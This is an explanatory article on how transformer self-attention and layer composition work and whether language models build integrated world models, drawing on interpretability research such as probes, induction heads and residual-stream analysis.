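# Self-attention, internal world models and data efficiency in transformer language models

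## The question, and what would count as an integrated world model

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce whole answers by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Their characteristic operation, self-attention, lets them use earlier words when processing a later one.

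Researchers can write down every multiplication that a transformer performs, but they disagree about whether the network builds an internal model of what the text describes. Some think it does, and that it uses this model to make predictions. Others think it only weighs the preceding words, layer after layer.

### The parts of a language model

The program first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. One Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The program then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

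Each layer has a self-attention step and a feed-forward step. For each token position, self-attention computes a weighted mix of information from the vectors at that position and earlier ones only. The feed-forward step uses a small network to transform the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already at that position, and the running total across layers is called the residual stream. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, which is small by present standards.

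After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The prediction depends only on the final vector at the last token, so any information it uses from the rest of the prompt must reach that vector through the layers. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

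The parameters are the numbers that determine what each layer does, and large models have many billions of them. Training sets their values by running the network on real text, comparing its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusting the parameters slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. This step is repeated a vast number of times. During this first phase, the network receives no separate information about what the text describes, or that it describes anything. Developers then usually tune the model further, often with human ratings of its answers.

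### Two accounts of what the layers do

*Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) revives an old example from research on story understanding. Janet and Penny go to a store to buy presents for Jack. Janet says she will buy him a top, and Penny tells her not to, because he already has one. In a leading 2020 model's continuation, Penny adds that he will get a top, and Janet replies that she will get him one. The names and topic are right, and it is plausibly Janet's turn to speak, but the conversation makes no sense. Modern models handle this story correctly, but that alone doesn't show how they do it.

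Perhaps the layers jointly build up a record of the situation, in which a person called Jack owns a top, a second top is in the store, and Janet means to buy it. Each new sentence updates the record, and the record constrains what can sensibly come next. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a strong form of this view. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes a passage in which he describes text as "a projection of the world" and says that networks learn a usable, abstract representation of what lies behind it.

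The rival account starts from the attention step, which computes a weighted mix of earlier vectors. A stack of 48 layers would then perform 48 rounds of re-weighting. Words like "has" and "don't" would make some continuations more likely and others less likely, because similar patterns occurred in the training text. Such a system could perform very well without representing Jack's possessions. Mitchell names Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun among the researchers who attribute the success of language models largely to "approximate retrieval" from a huge store of training data. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* sets out a related view, that the networks learn great numbers of disconnected rules of thumb, some of which contradict each other. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand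 language in some non-trivial sense.

The dispute runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Do later layers compute on the results of earlier ones? The wiring allows it, since every layer reads a residual stream to which the layers below have written. Whether trained networks make much use of the opportunity is a matter for measurement.
- Does the outcome represent the world described, or only regularities in the wording?
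- If it represents the world, is the representation integrated, or does it consist of scraps that serve one purpose each?

Evidence of deep, step-by-step computation is not by itself evidence of a world model, because a network might use all of those steps to process grammar. A network might also hold correct information about every object in a story but fail to combine two pieces of it to answer a question that requires both.

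Andreas doubts that anyone can sharply separate a very good model of how words depend on each other from a simulator of the situation they describe. He suspects that many of the representations researchers have found accumulate what the text has said about each object, along with what that implies. For example, a vector that marks a beaker with "someone emptied this" records both the text's phrasing and the beaker's correct state.

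### What counts as a world model

"World model" has several established meanings. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, it usually means a component that predicts how the environment will change, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes. The program can then test actions without taking them. Engineers often build this component deliberately. For language models, the question is whether something similar forms without being designed, and if so, where.

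Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experimenters can test. Let w be a state of the world and α(w) the input that results from observing it. Cut the network at some layer, and write f₁ for the computation up to the cut and f₂ for the rest. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, such as a robot's place on a floor plan in contrast to the full state of a living room. The network contains a world model if some simple function g recovers the simplified description from the vectors at the cut:

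g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The match only has to be close. The function g has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the description itself, which would make the definition empty. In practice g is usually linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vectors.

Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude uninteresting cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. This can exclude even a rough picture of geography, since counts of which words occur together already contain one. A world model is "emergent" only if the output does not trivially contain it, so a representation of sentiment does not count in a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative. It is "causal" if its state determines some aspect of what the network produces. Their example is an older type of network that other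 researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked the reviewer's mood. When the researchers fixed that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text.

Li and colleagues' conditions require only a correct record of the present state, not an ability to simulate. Mitchell asks for more. She defines world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture causes and yield predictions. They should also be abstract and efficient to use. The two definitions can give different results for a network that tracks a game board with thousands of narrow rules, each valid for a few squares. Such a network can meet Li and colleagues' conditions if a linear function reads the board correctly and the network relies on it. Mitchell would not call this a world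 model, because the rules would not carry over to a larger board.

Andreas describes a scale of world models that covers both definitions. The weakest is a look-up table of stored answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which can be used to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, but not to predict where the planets will be next week. An orrery, a clockwork model with planets on arms, can be cranked forward to show their future positions, but it cannot show what would happen if Mars and the Earth changed places. That requires a full simulation. Li and colleagues' definition requires at least a map, while Mitchell's requires something close to a full simulation. In 2024 Andreas placed language models between the map and the orrery, and higher when they can write out intermediate steps.

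Beckmann and colleagues draw on philosophical work for two conditions that suit the experiments on language models well. They require that a world model be an internal representation whose structure matches that of the situation described, and that the network use it to produce its output. Such a representation can be spread across several layers. Li and colleagues compare the residual stream to scratch paper, on which several layers may write parts of a world model while others are already reading from it.

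### Probes, interventions and the logit lens

The methods for checking such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a given fact from the network's vectors. Suppose a researcher has many short adventure stories, some ending with a door locked and others with it open. She runs each story through the language model, saves the vector at the word "door", and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new stories, the vectors contain information about whether the door is locked. The probe has to be simple for the same reason as g above. As Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains in discussing a network trained on the board game Othello, a powerful probe may work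 out the state of affairs itself from a compressed copy of the input.

Even when a simple probe finds information in a network, the network may not use it. Li and colleagues imagine vectors with two parts, where one part contains a world model and all later computation uses only the other. A linear probe has thousands of numbers to choose from, so it can easily pick up information that has no effect on later computation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats what the probe finds as an upper limit on the relevant information the network could be using.

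Real models can represent a structure and still struggle to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave four openly available models a long random walk across it, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. The models' vectors for neighbouring words ended up close together, mirroring the grid. The researchers then added examples of a rule, such as "two steps down", shown only as pairs of words, and asked for the next case. The models got about 40 percent right on a four-by-four grid and struggled with most other layouts. Some models passed 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the errors can't be due only to an inability to follow the rule. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context if one can decode it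 but it plays no causal part in the response.

A follow-up separates the two properties even more cleanly. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed complete worked examples from other grids, with the words assigned differently, before the same question. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tried. In the models they probed, the examples increased the use of the grid representation but not its legibility. The probe could recover the grid about equally well with and without the examples, but erasing the grid from the vectors did more damage when the examples were present.

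An intervention is an edit to a model's internal vectors during a forward pass, and erasing is one kind. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate another kind with two prompts. The model completes the first, about the Eiffel Tower, with "Paris" and the second, about the Colosseum, with "Rome". They save the layer 20 vector at "Tower" from the first run and put it into the second run at the same layer. The model then places the Colosseum in Paris, so that vector was enough to change the answer in this setting. If the answer had stayed the same, the relevant information would have been somewhere else, perhaps spread over several layers, and an experimenter might have had to edit all of them.

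The logit lens applies the model's own last step, the conversion of a vector into next-token probabilities, to the residual stream at a middle layer. It shows what the model would predict if it stopped there, and it needs no separate classifier. A philosophy student at a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" into a Llama model. "Steward" ranked high at several middle layers, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The readout is approximate, because later layers may overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never show up as a likely next word.

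### What makes a world model integrated

Li and colleagues call world models that operate only on some inputs "local", and speculate that these may be the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. To count as integrated, a world model must stay consistent across contexts and be available to the computations that need it, and the network must reuse it across tasks.

Herrmann and Levinstein require consistency of anything that counts as a belief, because it lets an observer treat a model as having one view of the world. In earlier work, they tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had found something that correlated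 with truth in the original sentences, but the correlation did not hold when the phrasing changed.

Experiments on world models test up to four things: whether a probe can decode the situation from the network's internal state, whether interventions show that the network uses that information, whether different inputs that lead to the same situation produce the same internal state and predictions, and whether the representation helps with tasks other than the one that produced it. Under the third test, for example, a network should predict the same possible turns after two taxi routes that end at the same crossing. A network may fail this test even with an accurate map because it loses track of its position on the map, as Beckmann and colleagues found in one case. They conclude that neither good behaviour nor a faithful representation is enough on its own to settle whether a network has an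 integrated world model.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) uses astronomy to illustrate transfer to new tasks. Kepler's laws predicted where the planets would appear, but Newton's also applied to cannonballs and tides. Similarly, a network that predicts its training data perfectly may still be unable to handle new tasks.

Transfer also affects data efficiency, which is how little training data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A learner with a reusable model of the world should need fewer examples of each new task. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, sees such models as what lets people and animals learn so much from so little. Language models train on far more text than any person encounters, and the lack of an integrated world model is one possible reason they need so much.

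## What one layer of self-attention computes

Self-attention is the only operation in a transformer that mixes information between token positions, as Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* points out, so a model can relate two words only through self-attention.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" to show why a word's vector needs information from other words. Here "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", it would mean the road. A model that reads from left to right reaches "it" before the last word, so the vector at "it" should draw on both nouns.

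### One attention head, step by step

The attention step of a layer contains several attention heads, which do the same calculation with different parameters. The vector at position i as it enters the layer is written xᵢ. In the first layer, this vector represents only the token and, in many designs, its place in the text.

The head multiplies each vector separately by three matrices, which are grids of learned parameters, to produce three new vectors. Each number in a new vector is a weighted sum of the numbers in the original.

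qᵢ = xᵢW_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼW_K,  vⱼ = xⱼW_V

The query qᵢ describes what would be relevant to position i. The key kⱼ describes what position j offers, and the value vⱼ is the information position j can pass on. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 13* (2025) gives the example of a head that matches nouns with their articles in "the fat cat sat on the mat". The query at "mat" would represent something like "an article shortly before position 7", and the key at the second "the" would represent "an article at position 6". These two vectors would point in nearly the same direction.

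The head measures the match between query and key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It then divides by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) explain the division in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. If the numbers in both vectors are random with a variance of one, the dot product has a typical size of √dₖ, so longer vectors would produce larger scores by chance. They suspected that very large scores slow training, because small changes in the parameters then hardly affect the weights.

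Next comes the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and so gives it a weight of zero. Without the mask, the network could read the very token it is learning to predict. A function called softmax converts the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to one:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √dₖ)

Aᵢⱼ is the weight of position j in the result for position i, and m runs over all positions up to and including i. The head adds up the values with these weights and multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, W_O, which restores the length of the original vectors:

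oᵢ = (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ) W_O

The layer adds oᵢ to the residual stream at position i.

### A worked example

Suppose every vector in the chicken sentence has just two numbers. The key matrix leaves vectors unchanged, the value matrix swaps their two numbers, and the query at "it" is (√2, 0). Since dₖ is 2, the scaled score of an earlier word is the first number in its vector. Suppose also that only three words score high enough to matter, so we can ignore the rest, including "it" itself.

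| Word | Vector | Scaled score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |
| road | (1, 3) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (3, 1) |
| because | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |

Each weight is the word's exponential divided by their total, 11.11. The weighted sum is

0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (3, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 0) ≈ (0.8, 1.6)

and W_O then converts this into the head's output.

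Replacing "road" with a word whose vector is (3, 3) raises the score at that position from 1 to 3 and the weight from 0.24 to 0.71. The weight of "chicken" drops from 0.67 to 0.26, although its vector has not changed. The weighted sum becomes about (2.2, 2.6). If the head had kept the old weights and changed only the value, the sum would have been about (0.8, 2.1).

### Several heads and a feed-forward step

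A single head produces one average per position, which blends information from all the positions it attends to. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight heads in parallel. Their vectors had 512 numbers and each head's queries, keys and values had 64, so the eight heads took about as much computation as one full-size head. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, has 96 layers, each with 96 heads of 128 numbers.

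Textbooks usually describe the model as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the outputs. The heads in a layer therefore work independently, and none can use another's result until the next layer.

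After attention comes the feed-forward step. In the original transformer it is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the vector at one position, now including what attention has added. The matrix W₁ expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max function replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ brings the result back to 512. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. A layer applies the same parameters at every position, and no other position enters the formula.

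Feed-forward steps hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret them as a store of patterns. Each intermediate number measures how well x matches one learned pattern, and W₂ holds a vector to add when the match is good. The researchers sampled 160 patterns from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found a recognisable theme for every pattern. One in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to text that stopped partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

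The link between these patterns and predictions was weaker. In the upper layers, a stored vector's highest-scoring token matched the actual next token of the best-matching passage in up to 3.5 percent of cases. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004 percent, but most of the stored vectors could not be interpreted this directly.

One experiment suggests that a model keeps much of its knowledge in the feed-forward step. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) had small models memorise random pairs of items. A standard transformer stored 2.98 bits per trainable parameter. Freezing the feed-forward parameters at their random starting values reduced this to 1.13 bits, while freezing the query and key matrices reduced it to 2.25 bits.

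However, the division of labour between attention and the feed-forward step is not strict. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) deleted the feed-forward steps from a 20-layer design and trained it from scratch. Its prediction error was 0.47 nats higher, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by more than a third. But the deletion had also removed 72 percent of the parameters. When they instead compared two models of 24 million parameters, one with 20 attention-only layers and one with four ordinary layers, the gap shrank to about 0.006 nats. The remaining gap was concentrated in the questions that opened the training documents, where there was little earlier text to use. The gap was 0.04 nats for a pair trained on ordinary educational web pages, which require more stored knowledge. Extra attention layers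 can apparently do most of what the feed-forward step does, at least in models of up to 87 million parameters, the largest tested.

### How far "context weighting" describes a layer

Jurafsky and Martin call attention "really just a weighted sum of context vectors", with complications in how the model computes the weights and in what it adds up. This describes the averaging exactly. Ndubuaku and colleagues prove that a head's result, before the output matrix, always lies in the region enclosed by the values it averages, so a head can select and blend what the context supplies but can't add anything missing from it. In the worked example, the original three words could produce any point inside the triangle with corners (0, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 0), but no point outside it, whatever the scores.

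The most important complication is that the head computes its weights afresh from the content of each passage. Dong and colleagues tested how much this matters by building a transformer whose attention weights were random and fixed, the same for every text. They gave it up to 30 pairs of symbols, followed by the first symbol of one pair, and asked for its partner. A standard transformer answered correctly every time, and the fixed-weight version did so 11 percent of the time. The fixed-weight version was also worse at predicting educational web text, with a log perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.08, compared with 3.05 for the standard transformer.

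Another variant kept its query and key matrices at their random starting values but still computed the attention weights from the text. It found the partner 97 percent of the time and reached a log perplexity of 3.16. So the weights need to respond to the text, but training these matrices matters much less. Fixed weights were enough for some tasks, though. The model that used them learned to add ten-digit numbers perfectly and classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative slightly better than the standard model.

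The term "context weighting" can also mislead because a token's weight is often not its share of the result. The value and output matrices can lengthen or shorten the vector that the head copies from the token. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 (*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, 2021). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this effect in BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions. Earlier studies had reported that BERT's heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that the marker contributed little, because its transformed vectors tended to be short where its weights were high. Plots of attention weights are therefore a poor guide to what a head has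 passed on.

This description does not cover the feed-forward step, which sums vectors that come from the model's parameters, not from the context. Geva and colleagues note that the step formally resembles self-attention because it also computes a weighted sum, though its weights need not add up to one.

### What a single layer cannot look up

Elhage and colleagues trained models with one attention layer and no feed-forward step, and found that they could write out the models' behaviour as enormous tables. A typical entry links an earlier token, the current token and a likely next one, such as "keep", "in" and "mind". Where an attention head reads from depends on both the earlier and the current token, but how the copied information changes the prediction depends only on the earlier token. If one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must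 also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. A feed-forward step after the attention layer could correct this error, because information about both tokens is then available at the same position.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) describes a failure that one layer of self-attention cannot correct. Suppose a prompt lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then people's professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. To retrieve "doctor", a head needs a query about Helen. But all heads in the layer compute their queries from the vectors that enter it, and the vector at "John" in the question contains nothing about Helen. One head can retrieve her name, but the name appears only in the layer's output, so no head in that layer can use it in a query.

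Could the layer get round this by retrieving all the professions at once? Peng and colleagues prove that it can't if the list is long enough. Everything that a head takes from the list reaches the final position as one weighted sum of d numbers, plus the total of the weights. The query at "John" is the same whoever his mother is, so these numbers can't depend on whose profession the question requires. They would have to encode the entire list. With n people and n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits, while H heads working at a precision of p bits deliver only H(d + 1)p. Whenever

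n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

the layer must get some questions wrong. The proof allows any calculation at all on the heads' results, so a better feed-forward step would make no difference.

The bound is weak for large models. For one layer of GPT-3's size, at 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is about 198,000, so the proof applies only to lists of more than about 14,000 people. It doesn't show that a single layer would fail on a list of four people, although the layer would still have to carry professions irrelevant to the question in order to answer it.

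Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) obtain a similar result for a simpler lookup in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to find the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, which attention heads known as induction heads do in trained models. For a one-layer transformer to do this, the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the precision must grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, one head per layer is enough, and the vectors can stay the same size however long the text becomes, because the second layer computes its queries and keys from vectors that the first has updated.

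## How later layers build on earlier ones

Every layer after the first can build on the layers below it. This would not happen if each layer only re-weighted the words of the passage independently of the others, so the way layers combine is a direct test of that account.

### The residual stream

Let xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ stand for the vector at position i after layer l, so that xᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the vector for the token alone. Layer l updates it in two steps:

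yᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = xᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + Σₕ oᵢʰ

xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = yᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + FFN(yᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads. Their outputs oᵢʰ depend on the vectors x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ at position i and earlier positions. (Real models also rescale each vector before a step reads it, which the equations leave out.)

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A head typically works with vectors that have between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the stream, so it can write to a small part of the stream and leave the rest unchanged. What it writes remains unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. A head in layer 40 can therefore read something that layer 3 wrote, even if no layer in between has read or changed it.

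The residual stream has limited space. By the middle of a 50-layer model, the feed-forward layers have computed about 100 times as many intermediate numbers as the stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and feed-forward units mainly remove old information from the stream.

### Three ways for heads to combine

Leave out the feed-forward steps for a moment and consider a head in layer 2. Its input at each position is the token vector xᵢ plus whatever the heads of layer 1 have added there, oᵢ. Before scaling, the score that position j receives from position i is

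(xᵢ + oᵢ)W_Q · (xⱼ + oⱼ)W_K

and this multiplies out into four products:

- xᵢW_Q · xⱼW_K compares the two tokens. A head in layer 1 has only this.
- oᵢW_Q · xⱼW_K uses what an earlier head wrote at the position doing the looking. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition.
- xᵢW_Q · oⱼW_K uses what an earlier head wrote at the position under comparison, which is K-composition.
- oᵢW_Q · oⱼW_K uses both.

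To answer the question about the profession of John's mother, a later head depends on earlier heads for both the query and the key. One earlier head has to write "Helen" at the end of the question, so that the later head's query can be about her. Another must write "Helen" at the word "doctor", so that the key there can match that query.

In V-composition, the third kind, a later head copies information that an earlier head copied from another position. Suppose a head in layer 1 puts a weight of 0.9 on the previous token and a head in layer 2 puts 0.8 on it. Together they pass on information from two tokens back with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Elhage and colleagues treat such a pair as a single "virtual" head. A model of GPT-3's size has about 42 million possible pairs of heads in different layers.

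V-composition alone fits the re-weighting account fairly well, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Q- and K-composition do not fit it, because they make the attention weights in one layer depend on the output of an earlier layer.

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, uses all three kinds to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) re-examines the circuit, or group of connected components, that other researchers had mapped for this task. Some heads write each token's predecessor into the keys of a second group, which detects that "John" has occurred twice. The second group writes the location of the repetition into the values of a third. The third group changes the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output, so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

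### An induction head, step by step

The best-understood case of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence A B … A with B. In the text A B C A, preceded by a start marker, one head in layer 1 attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into a spare part of the residual stream. The vector at B then stores the current token, B, in one part and the previous token, A, in another.

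In layer 2, the induction head forms its query from the current token, its keys from the part of each position that records the previous token, and its values from each position's own token. At the final A, the query matches only the key at B. If a match scores 5 and every other key scores 0, the calculation runs as follows.

| Position | Token | Mark left by layer 1 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
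| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The head then copies almost only B into the vector at the final position, and the model's last step turns this into a high probability for B.

If we replace the first A with another token, D, the mark at position 2 becomes "D came before me", no key matches, and all five positions receive a weight of 0.2. The weight of B drops from 0.97 to 0.2, although B and the final A are unchanged, because layer 1 has recorded a different relation between two earlier tokens. This refutes the strong claim that each layer weights the context independently.

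Without the marks, a head at the final A could find the earlier A by comparing tokens, but it would then copy A. It could instead favour tokens that often follow A. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models doing roughly this, but the method works only when the text resembles the training data. The two-layer method works for any A and B, and they observed it on repeated sequences of random tokens.

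Sanford and colleagues considered matches on a single token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough when the head must match the last several tokens. Earlier constructions for this case used three layers.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether the mark in the key is really the missing ingredient. They changed the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key before it:

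kⱼ → s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This gives even a single layer access to the preceding token. Their measure was in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text gets longer. Ordinary one-layer models hardly show it after the first few dozen tokens. One-layer models with blended keys did, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than usual.

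An induction head is still a rule about text, and would complete a repeated string of nonsense as readily as a repeated fact.

### What training produces

The architecture lets any head combine with any head in a lower layer, but a trained model may use few of these connections. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads did not combine substantially with others, and most second-layer heads behaved like extra first-layer heads. The only strong composition they found was from a single first-layer head into the keys of the induction heads. They later corrected their chart of these connections because of a software error. In a separate test, they removed the contribution of chained copying (V-composition) and also found that it mattered little.

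A few connections between layers can account for nearly all of a model's performance on a task. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes two-layer models trained on a task that required them to use earlier examples in the input. After training, the researchers removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output but kept their effect on the second layer. Accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. The same removal had hurt performance more early in training, so the first layer had shifted from contributing directly to predictions to preparing information for the second layer.

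Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in every model with more than one layer. Before this period, the models predicted the 500th token of a passage better than the 50th by less than 0.15 nats. During it, that advantage rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" the second time it appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

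In small models without feed-forward steps, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only the coincidence in timing, and they noted that a model may first learn to combine layers at that same moment, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and distinguished induction heads from a second type, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The two types are correlated but distinct, so induction heads are unlikely to explain all in-context learning.

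More recently, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues traced induction inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024 (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). When given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". They split the residual stream into features, directions that each stand for something recognisable, and broke the attention scores down feature by feature. Heads in earlier layers had marked the first "Sally" with a feature for "last token was Aunt". At the second "Aunt", heads in later layers then attended to "Sally", partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle.

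To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of the most relevant heads, roughly 3 to 10 percent of the total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

The textbook circuit also appears in a much larger model, but in a messier form. Several kinds of match contribute to the same score. With "Aunt Mary Sue", for example, one match runs from "Mary" to "token after Mary", and an independent one links two features for aunts and uncles. When the researchers disabled some heads, heads in later layers partly took over their role.

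Matches in the higher layers also become more abstract. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads at all depths of the same model, and those in the early layers mostly copy literally. A later head matches rhymes. It attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream", then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Others match words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

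### Which vectors can influence which

Attention in layer m reads the vectors that layer m − 1 has left at the current position and earlier ones. It follows that xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ can affect a different vector xⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ only if

i ≤ j and l < m

Information can move up through the layers, either at the same position or to later positions in the text. For example, the third word's vector after layer 10 can influence the fiftieth word only from layer 11 onwards, even when the model processes the fiftieth word much later. A later word can't change an earlier word's vector. No other layer uses the top layer's output, so it serves only to predict the next token.

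Attention can carry information across any distance in the text in one step, but each step takes one layer. A longer passage adds vectors but not layers, so it doesn't increase how many updates a model can make in one pass when each update depends on the one before.

Designers accept this restriction because it makes training fast. The whole text is available during training, and the computation at each position doesn't depend on other positions' results from the same layer or a higher one. The computer can therefore process all positions in parallel, one layer at a time. If the first layer at each position depended on the last layer's result from the previous position, the computer would have to process the text one position at a time.

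When a model generates text, information has one route from the top layer back to the bottom. The program picks a token from the top layer's prediction and feeds it into the bottom layer at the next position. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, calculate how little information this route can carry. A choice among 100,000 tokens can convey at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, whereas a vector of 1,600 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 25,600 bits. The route is missing while the model reads a prompt, because the next token then comes from the user. In chain of thought, the model uses the route heavily by writing out intermediate results, which it can then process from the first layer up.

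Researchers have tried for some time to pass more information from later layers at one token to earlier layers at the next. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) objected that a transformer does not use the most abstract vectors it has already computed for earlier words when it processes the next one. The design in *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) passes the output of each step at one token to steps at the same depth or lower at the next token. Tirosh and colleagues feed back the chosen token along with a list of up to 1,024 likely next tokens and their probabilities. To keep training parallel, they take these lists from a second, already trained model, which can compute them for the whole text in advance. The model being trained learns to produce its own lists and uses those when it generates text. Standard transformers have none of these connections,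 and training cannot add them.

### Many vectors instead of one store

A transformer has a separate vector for each position at each layer, so its world model isn't one central record that each sentence partly overwrites. If a door is locked on page one of a story and someone opens it on page two, the second event can't change the vectors for page one. A later layer has to use both to determine which still holds.

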